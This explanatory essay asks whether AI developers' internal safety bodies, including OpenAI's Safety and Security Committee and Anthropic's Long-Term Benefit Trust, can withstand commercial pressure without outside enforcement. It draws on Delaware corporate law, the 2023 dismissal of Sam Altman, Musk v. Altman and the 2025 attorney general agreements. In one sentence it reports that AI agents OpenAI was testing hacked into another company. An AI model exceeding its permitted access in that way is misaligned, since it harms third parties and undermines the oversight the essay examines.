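# Do AI companies' internal safety bodies need outside enforcement to withstand commercial pressure?

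## Internal safety bodies, outside enforcement and how to tell whether a safeguard survived

Companies that build advanced AI systems have set up internal safety bodies, which are boards, trusts and committees within the company whose job is to weigh safety against business aims. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to delay or stop the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

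These arrangements require little sacrifice when the safe decision is also the profitable one. Commercial pressure arises when it is not, because a cautious choice can delay a release, lose a customer, upset investors or lower the value of employees' shares. Some people think a well-designed internal body can withstand this pressure. Others think it will give way without outside enforcement, meaning that someone the company does not appoint can issue orders or impose penalties when the company breaks a safety duty. Judging between these views requires knowing who holds which power, which is mostly a matter of company law.

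### Who controls a company, and who can sue it

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the executives run the business. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they may look after employees or the public only as a means to that end. When control of the company is up for sale, the duty narrows to getting the best price (the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case). Shareholders who think the directors have failed in these duties can sue them, often in the company's own name, but customers and neighbours cannot.

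OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute has no formula for the balance and leaves outsiders almost nothing to enforce. Directors owe no duty to a member of the public on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A decision about the balance meets the director's legal duty if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who own, alone or with others, at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. For a company listed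 on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

If a private company is worth $100 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue costs $2 billion. Once the company lists, a $2 million stake is enough. A stock-market listing therefore lets many more people sue, even though most people regard it as a source of commercial pressure. But those who can sue are still investors, and they could just as well complain that the directors spent too much on safety.

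A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would raise two existing lenders' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court held that directors of such a company do not have to pursue the best price alone, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. It dismissed the claims, partly because the shareholders had challenged only the committee's search for a better offer and not its balancing as a whole. Greco and Guarnera read the statute as protecting the decisions of informed, unconflicted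 directors unless those decisions amount to outright waste. A board can therefore put either safety or money first without much fear of its shareholders.

Anthropic makes a similar criticism of the form in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that public benefit status permits directors to weigh the public's interests but leaves them directly accountable only to shareholders. A company can also drop the status. *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes how Delaware cut the shareholder vote required to adopt or drop it from two-thirds to a simple majority.

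A nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote out its directors, and the directors usually choose their own successors. A nonprofit is supposed to benefit the public, but the public is badly placed to sue, so a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Delaware's attorney general has authority over that nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it has significant operations there, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Both offices had to approve any plan under which the nonprofit gave up control of the business. The power to refuse a plan in advance is much stronger than a right to sue afterwards. Private individuals can also try the courts. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI over its change of course, and a federal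 jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

Anthropic added a trust to its public benefit corporation structure. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of particular people, so someone else has to hold the power to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to draft the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this power belongs to the company itself and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They list no public official. A supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the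 trust has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a single share held by the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

### Kinds of outside enforcement

The simplest kind of outside enforcement is a private contract. If a company promises another party to respect a safeguard, that party can sue over a breach. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, for example, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. But the parties can renegotiate a contract, and a party with the right to sue may have commercial reasons not to.

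A government can also use its purchasing terms to influence companies, with agencies refusing to buy, or stopping buying, unless the supplier accepts certain conditions. This works only on companies that want the sale, and it can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, since an agency may want fewer safeguards than the supplier offers.

In a court-enforceable settlement, a company makes promises to a prosecutor, an attorney general or a regulator, usually to end a case, and a judge can order the company to keep them. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general, a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware, closely resemble such settlements. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in them. Fried and Reiter conclude that the attorneys general may intervene if OpenAI departs from the terms.

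Unlike all of these, a statute binds every company within its scope, including those that would never have agreed to it. California's SB 53, for instance, exposes large AI developers to penalties for failing to follow their own published frameworks. A licence goes further because the company needs permission before it may operate, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. Governments license nuclear plants and banks this way, but none yet licenses developers of the most capable AI models.

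### Five questions about any safeguard

The strength of a safeguard, whatever its legal form, depends on who can change the rule, who can remove the overseers, who can see a breach, who can compel a remedy, and what a company loses by defying the rule.

A company that can rewrite its safety policy can weaken it instead of breaking it, and even a statute may leave room for this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework meant to satisfy SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain argues that this framework is narrower and weaker than the older one, which OpenAI also keeps. If so, the penalties apply to the weaker framework.

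Removing overseers can weaken a safeguard just as rewriting its rules can, and even the possibility of removal gives overseers a reason to hold back. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Gioino that the members of Anthropic's trust will probably back off if investors strongly object. Fried sees this as a merit, because overseers whom nobody can dismiss may do too much as well as too little, and can hurt both the investors and the mission. That is a fair point, but a trust that backs off whenever investors strongly object does little to check them.

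Outside enforcers also need to find out about a breach. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and the board adopts the standards for measuring progress. Employees are often the first to see a breach but may have no power to compel the company to do anything, while an attorney general, who has that power, may hear of it months later or never.

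### When a costly promise is worth keeping

The cost of defiance can be put as a simple condition. A company keeps a costly promise when

*C* < *p* × *F* + *R*

where *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* is the chance that someone enforces it, *F* is the penalty if they do, and *R* is what the company would lose anyway in staff, customers and reputation by breaking it.

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until outside testers have finished testing it (all the numbers here are invented). The testers want two more months, and the delay would cost the company $400 million. If it releases early, it will lose $200 million as some staff and customers leave, and there is a 10% chance that an enforcer will also make it pay $1 billion. The expected penalty is $100 million, so the total expected loss is $300 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company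 releases early. The table shows what happens with different numbers.

| Situation | *p* | *F* ($m) | *R* ($m) | *p* × *F* + *R* ($m) | Promise costing $400m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | Broken |
| Enforcement likelier | 30% | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | Kept |
| Penalty larger | 10% | 3,000 | 200 | 500 | Kept |
| Staff and customers angrier | 10% | 1,000 | 350 | 450 | Kept |
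| Small fine, certain to come | 100% | 10 | 200 | 210 | Broken |
| No enforcer at all | 0% | – | 450 | 450 | Kept |

A small fine does little even when it is certain. Outside enforcement is not strictly necessary, because *R* can be sufficient by itself if enough staff and customers would leave. Whether *R* is ever that large in practice is an empirical question. *R* can also have the wrong sign, meaning that staff would leave if a decision stood rather than if it were abandoned. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

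The chance of enforcement, *p*, is the chance that someone notices the breach, times the chance that they decide to act, times the chance that they win. If those chances are 50%, 50% and 40%, *p* is the 10% in the example, and doubling any one of them doubles *p*. The five questions bear on these chances. Secrecy lowers the chance that anyone notices, and a high bar to suing lowers the chance that anyone acts. If the company can rewrite the rule beforehand, *p* drops to zero because there is no breach to punish.

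The condition is crude because it treats a company as a single decision-maker that knows all its odds. In practice, shareholders bear most of a fine, and the executive who took the risk may have left by the time it is imposed. The penalty also need not be money. A court order that blocks the release removes the gain itself, and a rich company cannot simply pay to avoid it. Some directors will keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it. That belief can be treated as a lower *C*, but it lasts only as long as those directors, or successors who share it, stay on the board.

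### Survival on paper and survival in use

A safeguard survives on paper if it keeps its formal powers after commercial pressure. It survives in use if it changes or delays a decision that the company had a commercial reason to take. A safeguard can survive in one sense but not the other. For example, a committee may keep its veto for years but never dare to use it, or a board may block a release and lose its powers a week later.

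It is fairly easy to check whether a safeguard survives on paper, because charters and agreements are documents, but harder to check whether it survives in use. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. That is evidence of use, but Not For Private Gain points out that the details of when and why are missing, and a week's delay to a minor product would show much less than a month's delay to a flagship. A lack of recorded objections is also ambiguous, because executives may not propose a release that they expect the committee to stop, in which case the veto works without leaving a record.

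A body that has never faced a costly decision is untested, because its clean record is equally consistent with a strong safeguard and an empty one. For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private, and an observer in 2020 could reasonably have called the arrangement a success. In 2021 it broke down publicly over sales in Israel. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trust has not yet been tested. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point about the company's listing in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

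### What a handful of companies can show

There are too few comparable cases to estimate a failure rate. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that took money from profit-seeking investors and also gave self-appointed guardians, with a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests, the power to override them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission-controlled companies such as Bosch and Patagonia have no such investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do, but the missions of the bodies that control them are compatible with profit.

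Firms also did not get their safety structures at random. Anthropic's founders chose theirs because they already worried about the effects of AI, so if the company behaves cautiously, the trust may be the reason, or the founders may have behaved that way without it. OpenAI inherited its structure from its nonprofit beginnings. Outside enforcement is not random either. Officials step in where the law gives them power over a company or after something has gone wrong, so companies with an enforcer also differ from those without one in other ways. Fried and Reiter expect firms without safeguards to rush into whatever business a firm with them gives up, so a safety body can withstand commercial pressure at its own company and still do little for the public.

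Studying one company before and after a change in who holds power avoids some of these problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have lost control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, it announced a new plan that kept the nonprofit in control, although the company still needed investors' money. OpenAI attributed the change to conversations with those two offices and with civic leaders. That leaves some doubt about how much the attorneys general did alone, but much less than a comparison between OpenAI and an ice-cream maker would.

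## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI changed its restructuring plan after talks with two attorneys general. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court or official ever ruled against it, but Altman was back five days later.

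### The board's powers

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 the founders thought that building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary, according to the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling. In this "capped-profit" company, investors could earn only up to a limit, and the nonprofit would share in any profits beyond it.

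The cap on investors' profits was very high. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for up to $20 billion of the profits, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023 for up to $60 billion. The $60 billion limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The company's overall cap was above $250 billion. Investors could still gain a great deal from fast growth, so the cap did little to relieve commercial pressure.

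The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, though, and its directors owed their duty to the charitable mission rather than to investors. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist). The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, staff or a regulator.

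### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said they dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay as an employee, but he quit.

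On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was trying to hire Altman and Brockman. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified in 2026 that one aim was to stop them from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's company xAI. Microsoft also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

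On Monday the staff published the letter in which about 700 of some 770 employees threatened to take up that offer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* puts the count higher, at over 750. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

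On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### What the witnesses and the law firm added

Later testimony does not support the idea that the board acted on impulse or to stop some dangerous new model, which many people had guessed because the directors explained so little. Sutskever had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the sworn *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, he confirmed sending a 52-page memo to the independent directors rather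 than the full board. Toner told the court that Sutskever's approach to the directors had started the process, and that they acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any one event. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being told little.

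In public, Murati had seemed to side with Altman and signed the staff letter. But Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the dismissal, and trial evidence showed that Murati at first privately supported the decision while also discussing Altman's possible return. In recorded testimony covered by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

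In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate these events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that its public statement had accurately given its reasons, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the old board for hurrying, giving key stakeholders no warning, making no full inquiry, not letting Altman answer its concerns, and not foreseeing that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that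 the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

This is the company's own summary of a review for a board that owed its seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so the remark that removal was not required deserves some caution. The finding about safety is easier to accept because it fits what Toner said under oath, but it limits what the case can prove. The directors were trying to remove an executive they did not trust to keep them informed, not to block a release, so nobody learned whether they could have blocked one. The power to remove such an executive is arguably more basic, since directors who learn of a product from Twitter cannot weigh its risks beforehand.

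### Did the board lose to money or to its own mistakes?

The board may have lost because employees could quit and funders could withdraw their money, in which case even a well-prepared board would have lost. It may instead have lost because it explained its decision badly and had not planned for the reaction, in which case a more competent board might have won with the same powers.

Toner's testimony is the best evidence for the first. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* quotes her as saying that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" about how the directors could best serve the nonprofit's mission. The directors had no duty to protect the company's value, so they could in principle have let it fall sharply. But if nearly all the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would build much the same technology with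 no nonprofit above them, and the board would lose what it was there to control. California law made the threat more credible, because it voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Plenty of evidence also supports the second explanation. Nearly all of WilmerHale's criticisms of the process concern preparation. The first interim chief executive lasted two days. The directors had a 52-page memo and showed the public none of it. Nadella, whose company had put $13 billion into OpenAI by then, could not get a clear account of their reasons and called the episode "amateur city" on the witness stand.

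Not everyone signed the letter for money. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that the reason for signing was fear that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which Campbell expected to care even less about safety. Someone with that worry might have backed the board if it had offered a believable plan for keeping the company together.

Even if the board had fully explained the dismissal, Nadella would probably still have made his offer, because keeping OpenAI's researchers away from Google and xAI would have been worth a lot to Microsoft. The share sale would also still have been at risk. Altman kept his job after much of the evidence against him came out at the 2026 trial, but that is weak evidence about 2023, when the company was far smaller and more of the people who shared the directors' doubts still worked there.

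The board therefore seems to have lost mainly because of money and the staff's freedom to leave, with its own mistakes making the defeat quicker and more lopsided. A better-prepared board might have kept a third or half of the staff, and perhaps that would have been enough for it to stay in control, but it still could not have stopped the rest from leaving.

### Who could have enforced the board's authority?

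The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervised the nonprofit, and either could have gone to court if its directors had misused its assets or abandoned its purpose. But it is hard to say what they could have sued over that week, because employees were allowed to resign, Microsoft was allowed to hire them, and directors were allowed to step down. Nobody had broken a rule, so the chance of enforcement, which is part of the condition for keeping a costly promise, was close to zero. A judge could have confirmed that the dismissal was valid, but nobody disputed that, and no judge would have ordered several hundred engineers to keep working at OpenAI under Emmett Shear.

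An attorney general might still have helped by asking questions in public, or by insisting on a say in who replaced the departing directors. As far as is known, neither office did so during the five days. The offices had much more influence over the later restructuring, which needed their approval.

The remaining possible enforcers are donors. American law ordinarily allowed only an attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose, partly to protect charities from harassment by aggrieved members of the public. California's Supreme Court loosened this rule in *Holt* in 1964 by letting people with a "sufficient special interest" sue too. Whether a donor has such an interest became a central issue in *Musk v. Altman*.

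### What Musk v. Altman settled

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-seeking business. Among other things, he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). In its request for a ruling without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no legal right to bring the claim and that there was no charitable trust to enforce.

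Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. On standing, according to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, she relied on *Holt*, on a 2005 case in which a donor won the right to sue over an endowed chair at UCLA, and on the latest edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law that expressly lets the person who created a charitable trust enforce it. She found that it did not matter that Musk had given through intermediaries. Nor did it matter that OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, because its main office and most of its activities were in California.

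Besides establishing standing, Musk had to show that he gave for a specific purpose, because an ordinary gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. He claimed to have attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. The judge thought the evidence on this was mixed enough to need a trial.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so Musk had to show that the breach happened, or came to light, after August 2021. He cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, while OpenAI cited its for-profit subsidiary of 2019,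 for which Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement before the launch. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach failed for the same reason. By late May Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal, and a second phase on antitrust claims was still possible, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026).

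So the case did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The trial judge concluded that a donor can enforce a charitable trust in California, an opinion other courts may follow but do not have to, and the case showed that such a donor must sue quickly. That is difficult when a charity changes gradually, as Musk said OpenAI had. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been challenging a subsidiary that still promised to put the mission first, and by 2024 it was too late.

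Donors also have motives of their own. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk did run a rival AI company. A rival may be the only private person willing to pay for such a lawsuit, but may also care little about the charity's purpose. Musk's suit was about the company's structure, and it would not have helped the four directors in November 2023, who needed help within days.

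### The five questions

The board's formal powers did not change during the crisis. The nonprofit still controlled the company afterwards, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive. But Altman had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. This would have required the board's consent, so anyone who wanted the change would have benefited from a friendlier board.

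Only directors had the formal power to remove directors. Yet the staff and Microsoft, without using any legal power, together pushed out three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

The board relied on the executives it supervised for information, and it learned the grounds for its main complaint because two of them, Sutskever and Murati, chose to share what they knew. The board could replace the chief executive, but neither it nor any outsider could make anyone work for the new one.

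Altman and the employees who supported him lost little by defying the board. Altman was off the board for less than four months. Employees who threatened to quit had jobs available at Microsoft, and his return removed the threat to their share sale. The directors bore most of the consequences, and their decision was reversed within a week, so the safeguard failed when they used it.

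## OpenAI's safety committee after the 2025 agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has outside backing, at least formally, which the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lacked. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Nine months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company, and in November 2026 California sued. These events give some evidence of how much an outside enforcer adds to an internal safety body.

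### How the attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI wanted to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

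OpenAI announced its plan that December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education and have no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because their authority over OpenAI comes through the charity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI replaced the plan in May 2025 with one that kept the nonprofit in control.

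The two offices negotiated over that version for another five months. Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had made several changes because of the talks. These statements are believable because OpenAI could not easily restructure while either office objected. By themselves they would prove little, since officials like to claim credit and companies like to look cooperative.

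| | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Nonprofit votes as a minority shareholder | Nonprofit appoints all of them |
| Safety decisions | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, at best | Directors consider only the mission |
| Stopping a release | Nonprofit has no power to do so | Nonprofit's safety committee can do so |
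| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit, with notice and regular meetings |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion (reported) | About $130 billion, or 26% |

The new terms look less impressive next to OpenAI's earlier structure because they put the mission before profit only in decisions about safety and security, not in every decision. Not For Private Gain, for example, criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the interests of the public and shareholders can also conflict. The attorneys general preserved part of the nonprofit's power and added more specific commitments to it.

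### What OpenAI agreed to

The most important provision of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against shareholders' interests as directors usually do.

The rule is hard to police because it is expensive to pursue OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to release a model early can sincerely argue that the revenue will serve the mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the director was thinking of the shareholders instead.

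The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety in model development and release. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the company and the nonprofit gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, and OpenAI must send Bonta's office that contract and any material amendments.

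The exact scope of these powers is not public. The memorandum refers to a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not released, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI reads the phrase narrowly, the committee's powers, though strong, apply to very few decisions.

Under the agreement, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can the other shareholders by a two-thirds vote, though those shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The safety committee's chair may sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though the chair can observe all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University,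 as the first chair under these terms. It also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change in the company's mission, or a cut in its own rights to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to study such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

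Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same 21 days' notice as giving up control of the company. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and Bonta included OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state when he listed for Fortune what his office had won. A state that wants a company's jobs and taxes is under some commercial pressure too. An attorney general who enforces safety terms has to be willing to upset a very large local employer, and Bonta's successors may be less willing than he later proved to be.

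### What happens if OpenAI breaks a term

The memorandum sets no fine or automatic consequence for a breach, so if OpenAI broke a term, California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to sue and ask a judge to order the company to comply. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority OpenAI accepted in advance. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and Bonta reserved all his other legal rights.

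That remedy works much better for some terms than for others. A judge can easily tell whether OpenAI has filled a board seat or published a report, and can order it to do so. The agreement also provides for a committee with the power to halt releases, but if the committee had that power and chose not to use it, a judge would have much less to order.

Charity law partly fills this gap. The nonprofit's directors owe a duty to its mission, so Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorney general would have to prove what the committee's members knew and why they acted, using records that OpenAI holds.

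According to Delaware's announcement, Jennings agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI make a similar list of commitments, and she will receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. The announcement names no remedy for a breach. Jennings has the ordinary powers of an attorney general over a Delaware charity, and she said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

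Both attorneys general gave up their strongest position when they let the restructuring go ahead. OpenAI needed their agreement before October 2025, so delay hurt the company, but since then it has hurt the attorneys general. If the nonprofit's directors ever decide to give up control, the memorandum entitles Bonta's office to three weeks' notice, in which it could prepare a lawsuit, but not to a veto.

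The agreement does even less to stop OpenAI from weakening the committee. OpenAI promised that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the same paragraph requires OpenAI to notify Bonta before making material changes to the committee's authority, with no minimum notice period. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a duty to give notice of changes implies a right to make them, and Bonta's lawyers could answer that the promise takes precedence.

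Bonta also cannot make the terms stricter without OpenAI's consent, though he could investigate the company, or sue or threaten to sue it under other laws. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him in May 2026 to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the nonprofit's governance gave enough independent oversight.

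### The committee's record

Kolter gave the only detailed public evidence of the committee at work when he testified in the Musk trial in spring 2026. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay on two occasions. On many others, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and these requests had also delayed models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

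If that is right, the safeguard has held up under commercial pressure, since even a short delay can cost money when rivals are releasing models every few weeks. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that cost the company little. OpenAI has not said when the delays happened. They may date from before October 2025, since the committee already had its powers under the 2024 resolution, and in that case the attorneys general had little to do with them.

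The committee's independence is more doubtful than its powers. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both. Directors who sit on both boards owe loyalty to the nonprofit's mission but must also consider the returns of the company's shareholders. The agreed remedy is an annual training session on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to give.

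The nonprofit and the company share nearly all their directors, which weakens several terms that look strong separately. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but most of its own directors would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. It can also enforce the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but most of the people deciding whether to sue would be suing a company they also direct.

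Some directors also have business interests in OpenAI's growth. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature it on its website. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner, and that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement. Taylor and D'Angelo were on the safety committee when Kolter joined it in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time. These ties make it harder to know how a majority would vote on a delay that cost billions, though they don't show that anyone voted for an unsafe release, and experienced technology executives tend to have investments in technology.

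The nonprofit also gains when the company does. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. But a nonprofit with a stake this large can afford to lose some of it, and a charity that owned nothing would depend entirely on the company.

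The committee also seems to have no staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive either. Without staff, the committee has to rely on the company's employees to tell it what could go wrong with the models. OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams over about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so the committee may have fewer specialists inside the company to ask.

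The attorneys general had foreseen this problem, and the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee appears to lack staff even though the nonprofit has a legal right to them, so the nonprofit's directors either have not asked for help or have obtained it without telling the public.

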